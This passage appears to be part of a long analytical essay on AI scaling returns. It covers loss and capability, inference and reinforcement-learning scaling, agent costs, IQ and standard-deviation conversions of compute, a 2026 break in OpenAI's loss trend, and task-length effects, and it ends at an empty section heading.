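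The same figures show that loss is a poor measure of how much capability has grown. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists a loss of about 0.91 for GPT-4 and about 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. In Ord's units, the later model is only 20% more accurate.

Training after pretraining accounts for some of the difference. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Kaplan still finds loss useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. But such a forecast also requires knowing how loss relates to performance on tasks, which can't be derived from the exponent of 0.05.

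### Paying more for each answer

Since late 2024, developers have also scaled inference compute, the compute a model uses each time it answers. In *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart*, Ord compares o1 with a deliberately brute-force method from *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), which runs a language model up to thousands of times on each problem and keeps the best solution. Between about 20% and 80%, the share of problems solved typically rose in a nearly straight line against the logarithm of the number of attempts. The o1 chart looks much the same. Ord guesses that o1 does better than brute force, but OpenAI removed the numbers from the compute axis, so nobody outside the company could check by how much.

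The slope of these lines depends partly on the problems in the test. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, then n independent attempts succeed at least once with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Raising that from 20% to 80% takes about seven times as many attempts, whatever p is. A benchmark mixes easy and hard problems, so the same rise in its score takes a larger increase in attempts; Ord finds that a hundredfold increase in inference is typical. The same method would look much more efficient on a test whose problems were all equally hard. For a single problem, returns are linear if we measure success by −ln(probability of failure), since every attempt adds the same amount.

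Ord is particularly critical of how people read the results for o3, OpenAI's successor to o1. On ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles that people find easy, o3 scored 76% at its lower compute setting and 88% at its higher one, while o1 reached at most 32%. But o3's lower setting used over ten times as much compute as o1's lowest, and its higher setting used over a thousand times as much. At the higher setting, o3 cost about $3,000 to do a task that an untrained person would do for $3. OpenAI had also tuned o3 for this benchmark, and the chart had no results for both models at the same budget.

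At the time, Ord expected the cost of a given performance to fall about fourfold a year, which would erase o3's thousandfold disadvantage in five years. gu-log's *AI Inference Costs Drop 5-10x Every Year* (2026) reports a faster estimate of five- to tenfold a year from Jean-Stanislas Denain of Epoch AI. At that rate, the gap would close in three to four and a half years.

Ord would be more impressed by a higher plateau or a steeper slope than by cheaper answers, which only shift the curve to the left and which he would not count as a great advance. A method would raise the plateau if, for example, it levelled off at 80% where earlier ones stopped at 40%. Alpha-beta pruning, which lets a chess program skip moves that can't affect its decision, doubles the slope by halving the exponent in the amount of computation a search needs. In METR's tests on machine-learning research tasks, human scores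 rose more steeply with extra time than those of the AI models. Ord asks developers to plot their models beside brute force and human performance, across overlapping budgets. This makes sense for judging a method, but a customer might care more about a shift to the left, such as one that cuts the price of a solved puzzle from $3,000 to $3.

### Why search tends to give logarithmic returns

There are general reasons to expect this shape. Suppose a system generates n plans independently and keeps the best. Let X be the quality of a plan, and let M(t) = E[e^(tX)], the average of e^(tX). If M(t) is finite, then for any positive t

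E[best of n] ≤ (ln n + ln M(t)) / t

The proof uses Jensen's inequality, which implies that e^(t × expected best) is at most the expected value of e^(t × best). That value can't exceed the expected sum of e^(tX) over all n plans, which is n·M(t). Taking logarithms gives the bound, so expected quality grows no faster than the logarithm of n. If quality follows a normal distribution, growth is even slower, and the expected best is at most √(2 ln n) standard deviations above average. The best of 10 plans is then about 1.5 standard deviations above average, the best of 100 about 2.5, and the best of 1,000 about 3.2.

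Planning several steps ahead gives logarithmic returns for the same reason as looking ahead in chess, if each extra step adds the same benefit. Combining ideas works the same way because the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of ideas. Good heuristics let a system ignore most branches, which increases the gain from each doubling of compute, but the number left to explore usually still grows exponentially.

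These arguments rest on assumptions that can fail. Each extra level of planning depth might bring a larger benefit than the last, instead of an equal one. The bound on the best of n also doesn't cover heavy-tailed distributions, in which a few plans are vastly better than the rest. A system that can recognise those plans may gain much more from searching.

Whether a quantity has a heavy-tailed distribution depends on the scale used to measure it. If X is normally distributed, e^X has a heavy tail, and M(t) for e^X is infinite for every positive t. The bound therefore applies to X but not to e^X, even though both rank plans in the same order. An engineer who scores plans on a scale like X could find that searching longer helps little, while a colleague who measures the same plans by profit in dollars, on a scale like e^X, could find that it helps a lot.

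### Reinforcement learning

Ord's later essays deal with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers and has produced the recent reasoning models. *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (2025) compares Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 with the earlier model that Ord assumed was its starting point. It separates the improvement at a fixed answer length from the improvement due to longer reasoning, which was up to 30 times as long.

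| Benchmark | Gain at a fixed length | Gain from longer reasoning | Share from longer reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 | 6 percentage points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME (mathematics) | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

The distinction matters financially because a developer pays for training once and for inference with every answer. But the data come from a single pair of models, and scores near 0% or 100% distort the shares. When Ord fitted S-curves to the AIME results instead of a straight line, the gain at a fixed length was still smaller than the gain from longer reasoning, but the gap between them narrowed.

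In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), Ord then estimated the gains from more training of this kind. On the o1 charts, a hundredfold increase in inference raised accuracy from roughly 20% to 80%, but a hundredfold increase in reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times as much training. Data from o3 are roughly consistent with this, with accuracy rising from 26% to 88% as training increased 10,000-fold. One likely cause is that reinforcement learning provides little feedback. In *The Scaling Series*, Ord estimates that it cuts the information a model can learn per hour of training by a factor of 1,000 to 1,000,000.

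Ord calculates that a developer would need about a million times more reinforcement learning to match the jump from one GPT generation to the next. This figure depends heavily on the assumption that a hundredfold increase in training is worth a thousandfold increase in inference, which Ord attributes to Jones's Hex experiments and to Epoch AI. Jones's own rate is about a fifteenfold increase in inference for each tenfold increase in training. At that rate, a hundredfold increase in training is worth a 225-fold increase in inference, and the reinforcement learning needed falls from a million times more to about 50,000 times more.

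Scaling up reinforcement learning was nonetheless cheap at first, because developers started with so little of it. If o1's reinforcement learning added 1% to the cost of pretraining, multiplying it by ten for o3 would have raised the total by only about 9%. Once the two kinds of training cost the same, another tenfold increase in reinforcement learning multiplies the total by 5.5. xAI's Grok 4 appeared to have reached that point by July 2025, and Ord concluded that the cheap gains were nearly over and that developers might no longer have a way to turn more compute into intelligence. He assumed that pretraining had stalled, but Mowshowitz notes that it began to improve again with GPT-5.3, so Ord's conclusion no longer holds for training as a whole.

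### The hourly cost of an AI agent

The pessimistic case is easiest to check by looking at spending. *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (Ord, 2025) uses a METR chart of time horizon against spending per task. It divides the spending by the horizon to get the cost of doing work that takes a human one hour. The human engineers on the chart cost about $120 an hour.

The models' lowest hourly costs ranged from $0.40 for Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 to $40 for o3. As spending on a model increases, its horizon grows faster than the spending until the hourly cost reaches its minimum, and more slowly after that. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour for 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour for two-hour tasks, while o3 cost $350 an hour at its full horizon of an hour and a half. Models with longer horizons tended to have higher hourly costs, which Ord considered moderate evidence that these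 costs were rising exponentially. He cautioned that METR had estimated the OpenAI prices from o1, an expensive model.

METR's records of individual runs point to much lower costs. When frontier models succeed at tasks near their 50% horizon, the median run costs roughly 3% of what a person would charge, and that percentage hasn't risen between model generations. For GPT-5, the median successful run on a one- to two-hour task cost $1.29. Successful runs may be unusually cheap, but the percentage shows no upward trend even when failures are counted.

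Ord's method overstates the hourly cost because a time horizon summarises performance on tasks of many lengths. A higher spending limit lets a model finish some tasks of four hours or more, which raises its estimated horizon. Ord then divides the price of a four-hour task by a horizon of perhaps an hour and a half. The run data are better evidence of what an employer would pay, and they give little support to the claim that agents are becoming more expensive relative to people.

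### What the gains are worth

Returns look steeply diminishing when cost and performance are measured in familiar units, as in an early projection by CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University. It put the share of AI-written programs that work at about 65% for a model with a $10 million computing budget, 75% for $100 million, 80% for $1 billion and 90% for $1 trillion. The average price of each additional percentage point rises from $9 million to $180 million and then to about $100 billion.

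Returns diminish less steeply when measured by the failure rate, which falls from 35% to 25%, 20% and 10%. Each tenfold increase in spending removes 20% to 30% of the remaining failures. Someone who has to fix every broken program might prefer this measure. Record pass rates had already exceeded the projection because users found better ways to apply existing models.

Ord accepts that financial returns may scale far better than technical measures do. How much better they must scale to outpace compute depends on the technical measure. If 1/loss grows as compute to the power 0.05, revenue must grow faster than the 20th power of 1/loss. If the measure is instead the probability of the next token, the same threshold is only about the 4.6th power of that probability.

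If revenue did grow faster than compute, Ord would expect a few companies to invest as much as they could. He thinks the researchers who first backed scaling understood its cost, but saw that models thousands of times larger were still affordable and that systems able to replace more than half of human labour would be worth the price. Revenue from each model might pay for the next until electricity, chips or training data ran short, or until models became good enough to find better algorithms themselves.

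## The view that each tenfold increase in compute buys a steady gain

Ord distrusts logarithmic axes because they hide how many more resources each step takes. Other writers accept that each step takes more, but still regard orders of magnitude as the natural unit because AI results form simpler and more regular patterns on that scale. They think each tenfold increase in compute adds about as much intelligence as the one before. Altman's remark about the logarithm of resources is a short version of this idea, and *Intelligence scales as the logarithm of compute and data*, a 2026 LessWrong post, argues for it in detail.

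Part of the argument for a logarithmic scale is that it gives each year about the same space if effective compute grows roughly tenfold a year, as the post estimates. On an ordinary axis, the latest year's growth would take up 90% of the distance from zero to the current level. The logarithmic scale is therefore convenient while growth continues at that rate, but this doesn't show that each tenfold increase adds the same amount of ability.

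### S-curves and the people who design tests

The better evidence comes from how scores rise. Most benchmarks, by the post's estimate, go from below 10% to above 90% in six to 24 months, during which effective training compute grows by between half an order of magnitude and two. The average is about one. Plotted against the logarithm of compute, the score follows a symmetrical S-curve called a logistic curve:

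p = 1 / (1 + (C₀/C)ᵃ)

Here p is the chance of success, C is compute, C₀ is the compute at which a model succeeds half the time, and a sets the steepness. The odds of success, p/(1 − p), equal (C/C₀)ᵃ, which is a power law in compute, as are the odds of winning at chess. If p rises from 10% to 90% over one order of magnitude of compute, the odds rise 81-fold, from 1/9 to 9, so a is log₁₀ 81, or about 1.9.

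The curve is not symmetric on an ordinary axis. With C₀ set to 1, a model reaches 10% at 0.32 units of compute, 50% at 1 and 90% at 3.16, so going from 50% to 90% takes about three times as much extra compute as going from 10% to 50%. If a second benchmark took a thousand times more compute to master, its curve would also be a thousand times wider. On a logarithmic axis, the two curves have roughly the same shape and width but different positions. The post's author prefers the logarithmic axis because it gives the simplest description of the data.

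A commenter objected that these curves get their shape from how tests are designed. Nobody bothers to release a test that current models already pass, and designers make tests hard enough that models won't pass them too soon. Every test also has a maximum score, so gains must shrink near the top. The commenter thought the curves would look much the same however fast AI was improving.

This objection explains the S-shape well. It also casts doubt on the more interesting evidence, the similar widths. If designers aim for a test that lasts about a year, and compute grows tenfold a year, benchmarks will span about one order of magnitude of compute whatever the relation between compute and ability. Questions that people wrote without AI in mind would make a fairer test, provided the answers weren't in the models' training data.

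### How researchers estimate effective compute

A year corresponds to roughly one order of magnitude of compute only if better algorithms count as extra compute. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, estimates in Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* (2025) that effective compute, which includes those algorithmic gains, grows about 15-fold a year, or 1.2 orders of magnitude.

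To estimate a new model's effective compute, researchers can train models of several sizes with an older method, fit a curve, and find the point where that curve reaches the new model's performance. Suppose the old method's loss is

L = E + K·C^(−κ)

where E is the floor that extra compute can't remove. A new model with loss L₁ then has an effective compute of

C_eff = (K / (L₁ − E))^(1/κ)

Dividing this by the compute the new model used gives the saving from better methods. Because κ is small, the estimate is sensitive to errors in L₁ − E. If κ is 0.05, the exponent 1/κ is 20, so a 1% error changes the estimate by about 20%. The saving can also depend on scale, as in Davidson's example of a design that saves little compute in small training runs and much more in large ones.

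The formula gives no answer if the new model's loss is at or below the old method's floor, since no amount of compute would get the old method to that loss. New kinds of input cause the same problem. GPT-3.5 couldn't process images, so a larger version still couldn't have read a diagram in an exam question. Greenblatt avoided this by comparing GPT-3.5 with GPT-4 without vision, but that leaves out part of the improvement.

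Effective compute also depends on how researchers measure performance. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov examined 19 reasoning models with downloadable weights, released between January 2025 and July 2026. He predicted each model's score on Epoch AI's capability index from its release date and the loss of its base model, the version before later training. At a fixed loss, scores rose 6.9 points a year, about half the 13.3 points a year gained by the best open models. An effective-compute scale based only on loss would therefore miss about half of this progress. Ivanov doubts that the same proportion necessarily applies to closed models.

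Because effective compute is defined by matching performance, a new model always falls on the old method's curve. A chart of loss against effective compute therefore can't show that a new method has better returns, since any improvement is counted as more compute. To test whether gains are steady, researchers need to plot either physical compute on the horizontal axis or, on the vertical axis, a result they didn't use to estimate effective compute.

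### Logical compute and the electricity bill

Lu (2026), in *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings*, warns against absorbing every engineering gain into the definition of compute, because it then becomes hard to tell efficiency from bookkeeping. Lu interprets the compute in scaling laws as *logical compute*. This is the work a model would require if every part of the network were active for every token and all the arithmetic used the same precision. The energy that a developer needs is a separate quantity:

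energy = logical compute / efficiency

Efficiency here means logical operations per joule. Lu breaks it down into contributions from chips, lower-precision arithmetic, model architecture, and the software that keeps the chips busy. Two developers could reach the same point on a scaling curve with very different electricity bills, because the scaling law gives the amount of logical compute they need but not what it will cost.

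Lu then adds time to the law. Suppose a developer uses the same physical resources every year while efficiency doubles β times a year. After t years, the share of the original reducible loss that remains is

X(t) = (1 + (2^(βt) − 1) / (β ln 2))^(−κ)

With κ at 0.063, the value Lu uses for illustration, ten years bring the following results.

| Efficiency doublings per year | Logical compute after ten years, relative to the start | Reducible loss remaining |
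|---|---|---|
| None | 11× | 86% |
| 0.5, similar to Moore's law | 90× | 75% |
| 0.75, one every 16 months | 347× | 69% |

Each tenfold increase in logical compute removes about 13.5% of the remaining reducible loss. Because the percentage is constant, each increase removes less loss than the one before. The view that each tenfold increase brings a steady gain is therefore true of the logarithm of reducible loss, but only approximately true of loss itself.

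Without efficiency gains or bigger budgets, each tenfold increase in compute takes ten times as long as the last. The developer in the top row takes nine years to reach ten times the original compute and another 90 to reach a hundred times. Steady progress per year therefore depends on continued exponential growth in efficiency, spending or both.

Lu's examples of efficiency growth vary widely. The 16-month doubling comes from an estimate for image-recognition algorithms between 2012 and 2019, while the price of answering questions at GPT-3.5's level fell more than 280-fold between late 2022 and late 2024, or about 4.1 doublings of efficiency a year. Lu cautions that these rates aren't directly comparable. The image-recognition estimate also doesn't fit the model neatly, because it counts the operations needed to reach a fixed accuracy. Better algorithms of that kind reduce the logical compute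 required, not the energy used per operation.

### How test makers construct IQ

Few people have an intuition for reducible loss, so the LessWrong post converts orders of magnitude into IQ points. In the classic method of building an IQ scale, test makers give the questions to a large sample of people, rank them by raw score, and place the ranks on a normal curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15:

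IQ = 100 + 15z

Here z is how many standard deviations above average a person with that rank would be on a normal curve. Someone who outscores 84% of people gets 115, and someone who outscores 97.7% gets 130. The method produces a bell shape from almost any set of raw scores.

Ratios of IQ scores mean nothing because the zero point is arbitrary. If test makers had chosen an average of 500 and a standard deviation of 100, two people who now score 100 and 150 would score 500 and 833. The ratio of their scores would rise from 1.5 to 1.67, although neither person had changed. The post's author agrees that only differences matter, and expects that a lead of about 100 points would reliably win a contest of intelligence anywhere on the scale.

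Very high scores have a different problem. This table shows how rare each score would be if the normal curve continued indefinitely.

| IQ | Standard deviations above average | People with at least this score |
|---|---|---|
| 115 | 1 | 1 in 6 |
| 130 | 2 | 1 in 44 |
| 145 | 3 | 1 in 740 |
| 160 | 4 | 1 in 32,000 |
| 195 | 6.3 | 1 in 8 billion |
| 300 | 13.3 | 1 in 10⁴⁰ |
| 1,000 | 60 | 1 in 10⁷⁸⁴ |

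On a rank-based IQ scale, the highest-ranked person alive would score about 195, so a score of 300 corresponds to no one. According to the post, the data are reliable only up to about 145.

Item response theory places people on a scale so that their chance of answering each question correctly follows a logistic curve, rather than ranking them against each other. Harder questions can extend this scale beyond the abilities of the people who have taken the test. The post reports that IQ scores on this scale and on the rank-based scale are almost linearly related from about 70 to 145. The two diverge below 70, where severe disabilities make low scores more common than a normal curve predicts.

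### Fifty IQ points for ten times the compute

The post converts compute into IQ points by comparing the widths of two sets of curves. People's chance of answering a typical test question correctly rises from 10% to 90% over a span of 25 to 70 or more IQ points, with an average of about 50. AI models make the same rise on a typical benchmark with about ten times the effective compute. If both widths represent the same change in ability, a tenfold increase in effective compute corresponds to about 50 IQ points. The post presents this as a rough guess, with a range of 25 to 100.

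The agreement between the two kinds of IQ scale shows that IQ points roughly track the log-odds of answering a question correctly. It doesn't involve compute, so it can't by itself support the figure of 50 points per order of magnitude of compute. That figure depends on comparing the widths of the human and AI curves, which describe different things. The human width is for single questions, while the AI width is for whole benchmarks, whose mix of easy and hard questions stretches the curve. AI curves for single questions might be narrower, in which case each order of magnitude would correspond to more than 50 points.

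Direct measurements suggest a smaller gain. Maxim Lott's TrackingAI project tests models on IQ questions kept off the internet, to reduce the chance that they have seen the answers. The best scores rose from about 90 in early 2024 to about 125 in the first half of 2026, or 15 to 20 points a year. Effective compute grows about tenfold a year, so the gain per tenfold increase is also 15 to 20 points, which is below the post's range. The author regards this as a lower limit, because models master some kinds of question long before others. That may be right, but such uneven skills also make a single IQ score a poor description of a model.

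Another commenter doubted that the smaller models in a family were as far behind the larger ones as the exchange rate implied. On the offline questions, Claude 5 Opus scored 130 and the cheaper Claude 5 Sonnet scored 113. The author replied that developers often train small models on the outputs of large ones, which makes them better than you would expect from their compute.

The exchange rate also implies that two people 50 points apart differ as much as two AI systems with a tenfold difference in compute, yet human brains vary far less than that in size and energy use. As an explanation, the author suggests that some brains work more efficiently, or that only a small and variable fraction of neurons contributes to abstract reasoning.

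At 50 points per order of magnitude, going from IQ 100 to 1,000 would take 18 orders of magnitude more effective compute and about nine orders of magnitude more training data. The compute figure ranges from nine to 36 orders of magnitude across the author's range of rates, and is 45 to 60 at TrackingAI's rate. Of the 18, the author expects about five to come from better processors before they reach the Landauer limit, the minimum energy that ordinary computing must use to erase information. Better algorithms might supply another five. The other eight would have to come mainly from more power and hardware, and data centres already use around 1% of the world's electricity.

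These limits on compute apply whether or not "IQ 1,000" means anything. By the post's reasoning, a system with 18 orders of magnitude more compute would have passed through about 18 successive ranges of difficulty, each as wide as the range a typical benchmark covers. Calling this "IQ 1,000" adds no information about which tasks the system could do.

### Standard deviations of professional skill

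Greenblatt uses a scale closer to the workplace, based on an AI's rank within a profession. Greenblatt estimates that a tenfold increase in effective compute would raise an AI's skill by about 1.2 standard deviations, "with huge error bars", and would also allow three times as many copies to run 1.25 times as fast.

Rank is an alternative to standard deviations. In Greenblatt's rank-based version, the same tenfold increase in compute improves an AI's position 20-fold, for example from the 2,000th-best software engineer to the 100th-best. In a profession of two million people, the two scales correspond as follows:

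| Standard deviations above the median | Approximate rank | Improvement in rank from the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000,000 | – |
| 1 | 300,000 | 3× |
| 2 | 50,000 | 6× |
| 3 | 2,700 | 19× |
| 4 | 63 | 43× |

If an AI gained one standard deviation with each tenfold increase in compute, its returns would look steady when measured in standard deviations but accelerating on a logarithmic scale of rank.

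Greenblatt prefers standard deviations to rank because of evidence from Go. The best Go program that developers could train today with 10²⁵ operations might be three to eight orders of magnitude beyond the point where programs first beat the best human. Greenblatt expects it would easily beat the best player from a billion Earths. If rank improved 20-fold per order of magnitude, a program three orders beyond that point would only match the best player from 8,000 Earths. Around the level of top humans, though, rank may fit better, because AI systems have crossed that range more slowly than the standard-deviation model predicts.

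The figure of 1.2 combines several kinds of evidence. GPT-4 beat GPT-3.5 by 0.5 standard deviations on the SAT, 1.0 on the quantitative part of the GRE, 1.2 on the LSAT, 1.4 on the verbal part of the GRE and 1.9 on AP Calculus. These gains average 1.2, and GPT-4 had perhaps 10 to 30 times the effective compute of GPT-3.5, so the gain was about 0.8 to 1.2 per order of magnitude. OpenAI's o1-preview, o1 and o3 each improved by about one standard deviation on Codeforces, a programming contest site, and on the AIME mathematics contest. OpenAI said that o3 used ten times as much compute as o1, and Greenblatt assumes a similar increase from o1-preview to o1. Those increases were in reinforcement learning compute, whereas the exam comparison covers training as a whole.

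The figure for Go is higher. Between hours 15 and 40 of one training run, AlphaGo Zero went from about 2,400 Elo, around the level of the 1,000th-best human, to about 4,000, somewhat above the best human. It gained roughly 1.9 standard deviations, or about 1,600 Elo, with less than three times the compute. Jones found a much smaller gain in Hex, 500 Elo for each tenfold increase in compute, by comparing the best networks at each budget. Greenblatt notes that progress within a single run can look misleadingly fast, and that a larger version of AlphaGo Zero seems to have needed more compute to reach the same ratings.

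Brain size gives the highest figure. People whose brains are one standard deviation larger, or about 12% by volume, have IQs about 0.3 standard deviations higher on average. Ten times the volume would be about 20 such steps, which implies a gain of six standard deviations. But if a tenfold larger brain corresponds to an AI model with ten times the parameters and ten times the data, compute rises a hundredfold, and the gain is three standard deviations per tenfold increase in compute. Genes and ageing may also affect both brain size and IQ. Greenblatt gives this comparison little weight, which is sensible because it extrapolates from differences of about 12% to a tenfold one.

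| Evidence | Standard deviations per tenfold increase |
|---|---|
| Exams, GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 | about 1 |
| Programming and mathematics contests, o1-preview to o3 | about 1 |
| TrackingAI's offline IQ questions | 1 to 1.3 |
| AlphaGo Zero | 2 to 4 |
| Widths of human and AI success curves | 3.3 (range 1.7 to 6.7) |
| Human brain size | 2 to 6 |

The rows use different populations, and a standard deviation among competitive programmers isn't the same as 15 IQ points. But the three rows that test language models directly all show a gain of about one standard deviation per tenfold increase in compute. This suggests that 50 IQ points per tenfold increase is too high and that something nearer 15 or 20 is more likely, at least for the kinds of question on human tests. The contest results also show two roughly equal gains in a row, which mildly supports steady returns.

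Standard deviations become harder to interpret above the human range, as IQ points do. Greenblatt thinks human variation probably ends at seven to nine standard deviations above the median, and treats higher values as an extrapolation of whatever underlying factor makes some people more skilled than others.

### The sudden fall in loss in 2026

OpenAI's loss data offer a test of whether each year brings the same gain. Pachocki regards loss as central because he thinks most other techniques only harness the intelligence that comes from training a model to predict data. If each tenfold increase in compute cut loss by a steady amount, and compute grew tenfold every year, loss should fall in a nearly straight line over time.

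Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, writing for METR, put the acceleration since February 2026 at about sevenfold. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, gives METR's updated range as four to ten times, depending on how one fits the trend. Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but the change is less clear, partly because the loss had flattened less beforehand.

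These charts put dates on the horizontal axis, so the speed of the decline is a product of two rates:

fall in loss per year = fall in loss per order of magnitude × orders of magnitude per year

A jump in either rate would produce the break, but only a jump in the fall per order of magnitude would contradict the view that each tenfold increase in compute brings a steady gain.

A rough calculation suggests that faster growth in effective compute could explain most of it. Magic's results imply that each tenfold increase cuts loss on unseen code by about 8%. GPT-5.2's loss was still close to GPT-4's 0.91, although Mowshowitz notes that the larger GPT-4.5 had done about as well as the later GPT-5.5. After GPT-5.2, loss fell to about 0.76 in the model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. That drop of about 16% corresponds to 2.3 tenfold increases, or about 190 times the effective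 compute. At Epoch AI's annual growth rate of twelvefold, effective compute would grow 144-fold in two years.

This fits gw's explanation that OpenAI was catching up after two stalled years. gw points out that Greg Brockman of OpenAI described Spud, a model from around March 2026, as the result of two years of research. The five to six months between Spud and GPT-6.2 Astra were also long enough for another large training run, which outsiders estimate takes three to four months. The 8% in the calculation comes from another company's models and a different set of code. With a scaling exponent of 0.05 instead, the same drop would take only about 37 times the effective compute. In either case, the scaling law need not have changed.

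Calendar time is a less reliable scale. Before the break, loss fell by 0.022 a year, or about 2.4%. At Magic's rate, this means the effective compute behind OpenAI's base models only doubled each year. Counting each year as a tenfold increase in effective compute would have overstated OpenAI's pretraining progress before 2026 and understated it afterwards.

Measurement problems probably don't explain the break, though they can't be ruled out. Mowshowitz suggests that OpenAI may not have corrected for a change in how its models divide text into tokens, but that change came with GPT-4o in 2024, too early to explain a break in 2026. Newer models also train more heavily on code, which might make them look better than they are on a test made of code. But in the open models Ivanov studied, switching between code, web pages and other text made little difference to the results.

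Techkoll reports that neither Epoch AI's capability index nor METR's shows a change of trend to match the one in loss. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread that began in 2024, traces two earlier changes in Epoch AI's index. OpenAI's rate of improvement roughly doubled in mid-to-late 2024, when reasoning models arrived, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. People have attributed Anthropic's acceleration to AI agents helping with research, but nostalgebraist asks whether it was the same gain from reinforcement learning that OpenAI had seen a year earlier.

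According to Techkoll, Kaplan writes that large-scale reinforcement learning greatly raised scores on Epoch AI's index while hardly changing loss. Three METR researchers offer a related hypothesis that models may differ in how well they use long outputs, and that improving this skill could raise benchmark scores while barely changing the base model's loss.

The breaks therefore appear when progress is plotted against date, and they fall in different years for different measures. Nobody outside the companies can say whether they would also appear against compute. The chart of loss against training operations that Raschka wishes for would settle the question for pretraining. A chart of capability would also need to count the compute used for reinforcement learning.

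Open models offer a partial substitute. In Ivanov's formula, the index rises by a fixed amount for each equal drop in loss and by another fixed amount for each year. The formula accounts for 90% of the variation among the 19 models. Over a few orders of magnitude, each tenfold increase in compute lowers loss by a nearly constant amount. We would therefore expect this fit if each tenfold increase in pretraining compute raised the index by a steady amount, with other improvements adding to it over time. But 19 models over 18 months are too few to distinguish a straight line from a gentle curve.

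## The view that returns accelerate when measured by task length or economic value

Even if each tenfold increase in compute adds the same amount of capability, the results of that capability may grow much faster. In *Three Observations*, Altman takes this logarithmic view of intelligence and claims that its value is "super-exponential", but he gives no formula or data for the second claim. Whether returns to compute diminish or accelerate under this view depends on how quickly value grows with intelligence.

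### From a logarithm to a power law

Let C be compute, as a multiple of some starting amount, and let intelligence be I = ln C. Each extra unit of I then takes e, or about 2.7, times as much compute. Suppose each unit also multiplies value V by a constant factor, e^k. Then

V = e^(kI) = e^(k · ln C) = C^k

The exponential cancels the logarithm, leaving a power law in which value is proportional to compute raised to the power k. If k is below 1, returns to compute diminish even though returns to intelligence accelerate. If k is 1, value grows in proportion to compute, and if k is above 1, it grows faster than compute. Ten times the compute multiplies value by 3.2 when k is 0.5, by 10 when k is 1, and by 32 when k is 1.5.

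The result doesn't depend on the scale we choose for intelligence. If we measured intelligence in points half as large, each tenfold increase in compute would bring twice as many points, but each point would multiply value by only the square root of the old factor, so k would stay the same. We can therefore find out whether returns to compute diminish by measuring compute and value, which both have natural units.

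"Super-exponential" means that k also rises with intelligence. In the strict sense, value outgrows e^(kI) for every fixed k, and therefore eventually outgrows every power of compute, though that could take a long time. In this invented example, each tenfold increase in compute multiplies value by a factor twice as large as the previous one.

| Compute | Factor by which value rose | Value | Gain in value per extra unit of compute |
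|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 1 | – |
| 10 | 3 | 3 | 0.22 |
| 100 | 6 | 18 | 0.17 |
| 1,000 | 12 | 216 | 0.22 |
| 10,000 | 24 | 5,184 | 0.55 |

Returns to compute diminish at first and then accelerate. An investor who stopped at 100 units would have good evidence of diminishing returns but would miss nearly all of the value.

Altman's case for exponentially growing investment doesn't require k to reach 1, because algorithms improve at the same time. At Epoch AI's rates, training compute grows fourfold a year and effective compute twelvefold, so value grows by a factor of 12^k a year. When k is above about 0.56, that is at least fourfold, so total value could keep pace with the hardware even though each extra chip at any given moment would add less than the last. But much of that growth would come from better algorithms, which could also benefit a competitor who spent less.

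### What evidence would fix k

k is an elasticity, the percentage rise in value from a 1% rise in compute with everything else unchanged. Estimating it cleanly would mean comparing models of several sizes that one developer trained by the same methods at the same time, based on what the same customers would pay for each. Revenue over time is a poor substitute, as Ord's doubts about OpenAI's graphs suggest. Competition can push prices down towards costs, and revenue then understates what the models are worth to their users.

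Fogelson and colleagues regard revenue as an especially important measure of AI capability because exponential investment can continue only if revenue grows fast enough to justify it. It has so far, but they call for more work on how revenue scales with compute.

Davidson (2026) concludes in *Updates from METR report* that a moderate rise in Epoch AI's capability index recently led to a large increase in the quality-adjusted amount of research work AI can do. Davidson had expected a weaker effect. This supports a steep relation between capability and one valuable output, research work, but estimating k would also require knowing how much compute produced the rise in the index.

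### How small gains in accuracy add up

Long tasks provide a mechanism by which value might grow faster than capability. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, start with a model that gets each step of a task right with probability p. They assume that p stays constant, that steps are independent, and that the model never corrects a mistake. The chance of finishing H steps is then p^H. Setting this equal to a required success rate s and taking logarithms gives

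H = ln(s) / ln(p)

| Step accuracy | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 80% success | Steps at 99% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 7 | 2 | fewer than 1 |
| 0.99 | 69 | 22 | 1 |
| 0.999 | 693 | 223 | 10 |

Raising per-step accuracy p from 0.9 to 0.99 adds 62 steps to H, the task length at which a model succeeds 50% of the time. The next improvement, to 0.999, is a tenth as large in percentage points but adds 624 steps. When accuracy is high, −ln(p) is close to the error rate 1 − p, so H is about 0.69 divided by the error rate, and cutting the error rate to a tenth makes feasible tasks about ten times as long.

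Under the same formula, a benchmark could seem to stall while task length grows exponentially. Doubling the task length from 8 steps to 16 and then to 32 requires step accuracy to rise from 91.7% to 95.8% and then to 97.9%. Sinha and colleagues call the apparent diminishing returns an illusion. I think that is a little strong, because models rank in the same order on both measures, and accuracy does improve by less each time. Which measure matters more depends on the user. Fogelson and colleagues contrast an engineer who must check an agent's code every few hours, and so wants the highest accuracy over that interval, with one who wants to delegate the longest possible task.

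Returns to compute can also diminish when measured by task length. If the error rate is proportional to C^−α, where C is training compute, task length grows as C^α. Fogelson and colleagues calculate from the Chinchilla scaling law that halving the error rate takes about 90 times the training compute, so α is about 0.15. Doubling task length would also take about 90 times the compute, and increasing it tenfold would take about three million times. On this account, task length rises exponentially over the years only because effective compute does.

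### The running-sum experiment

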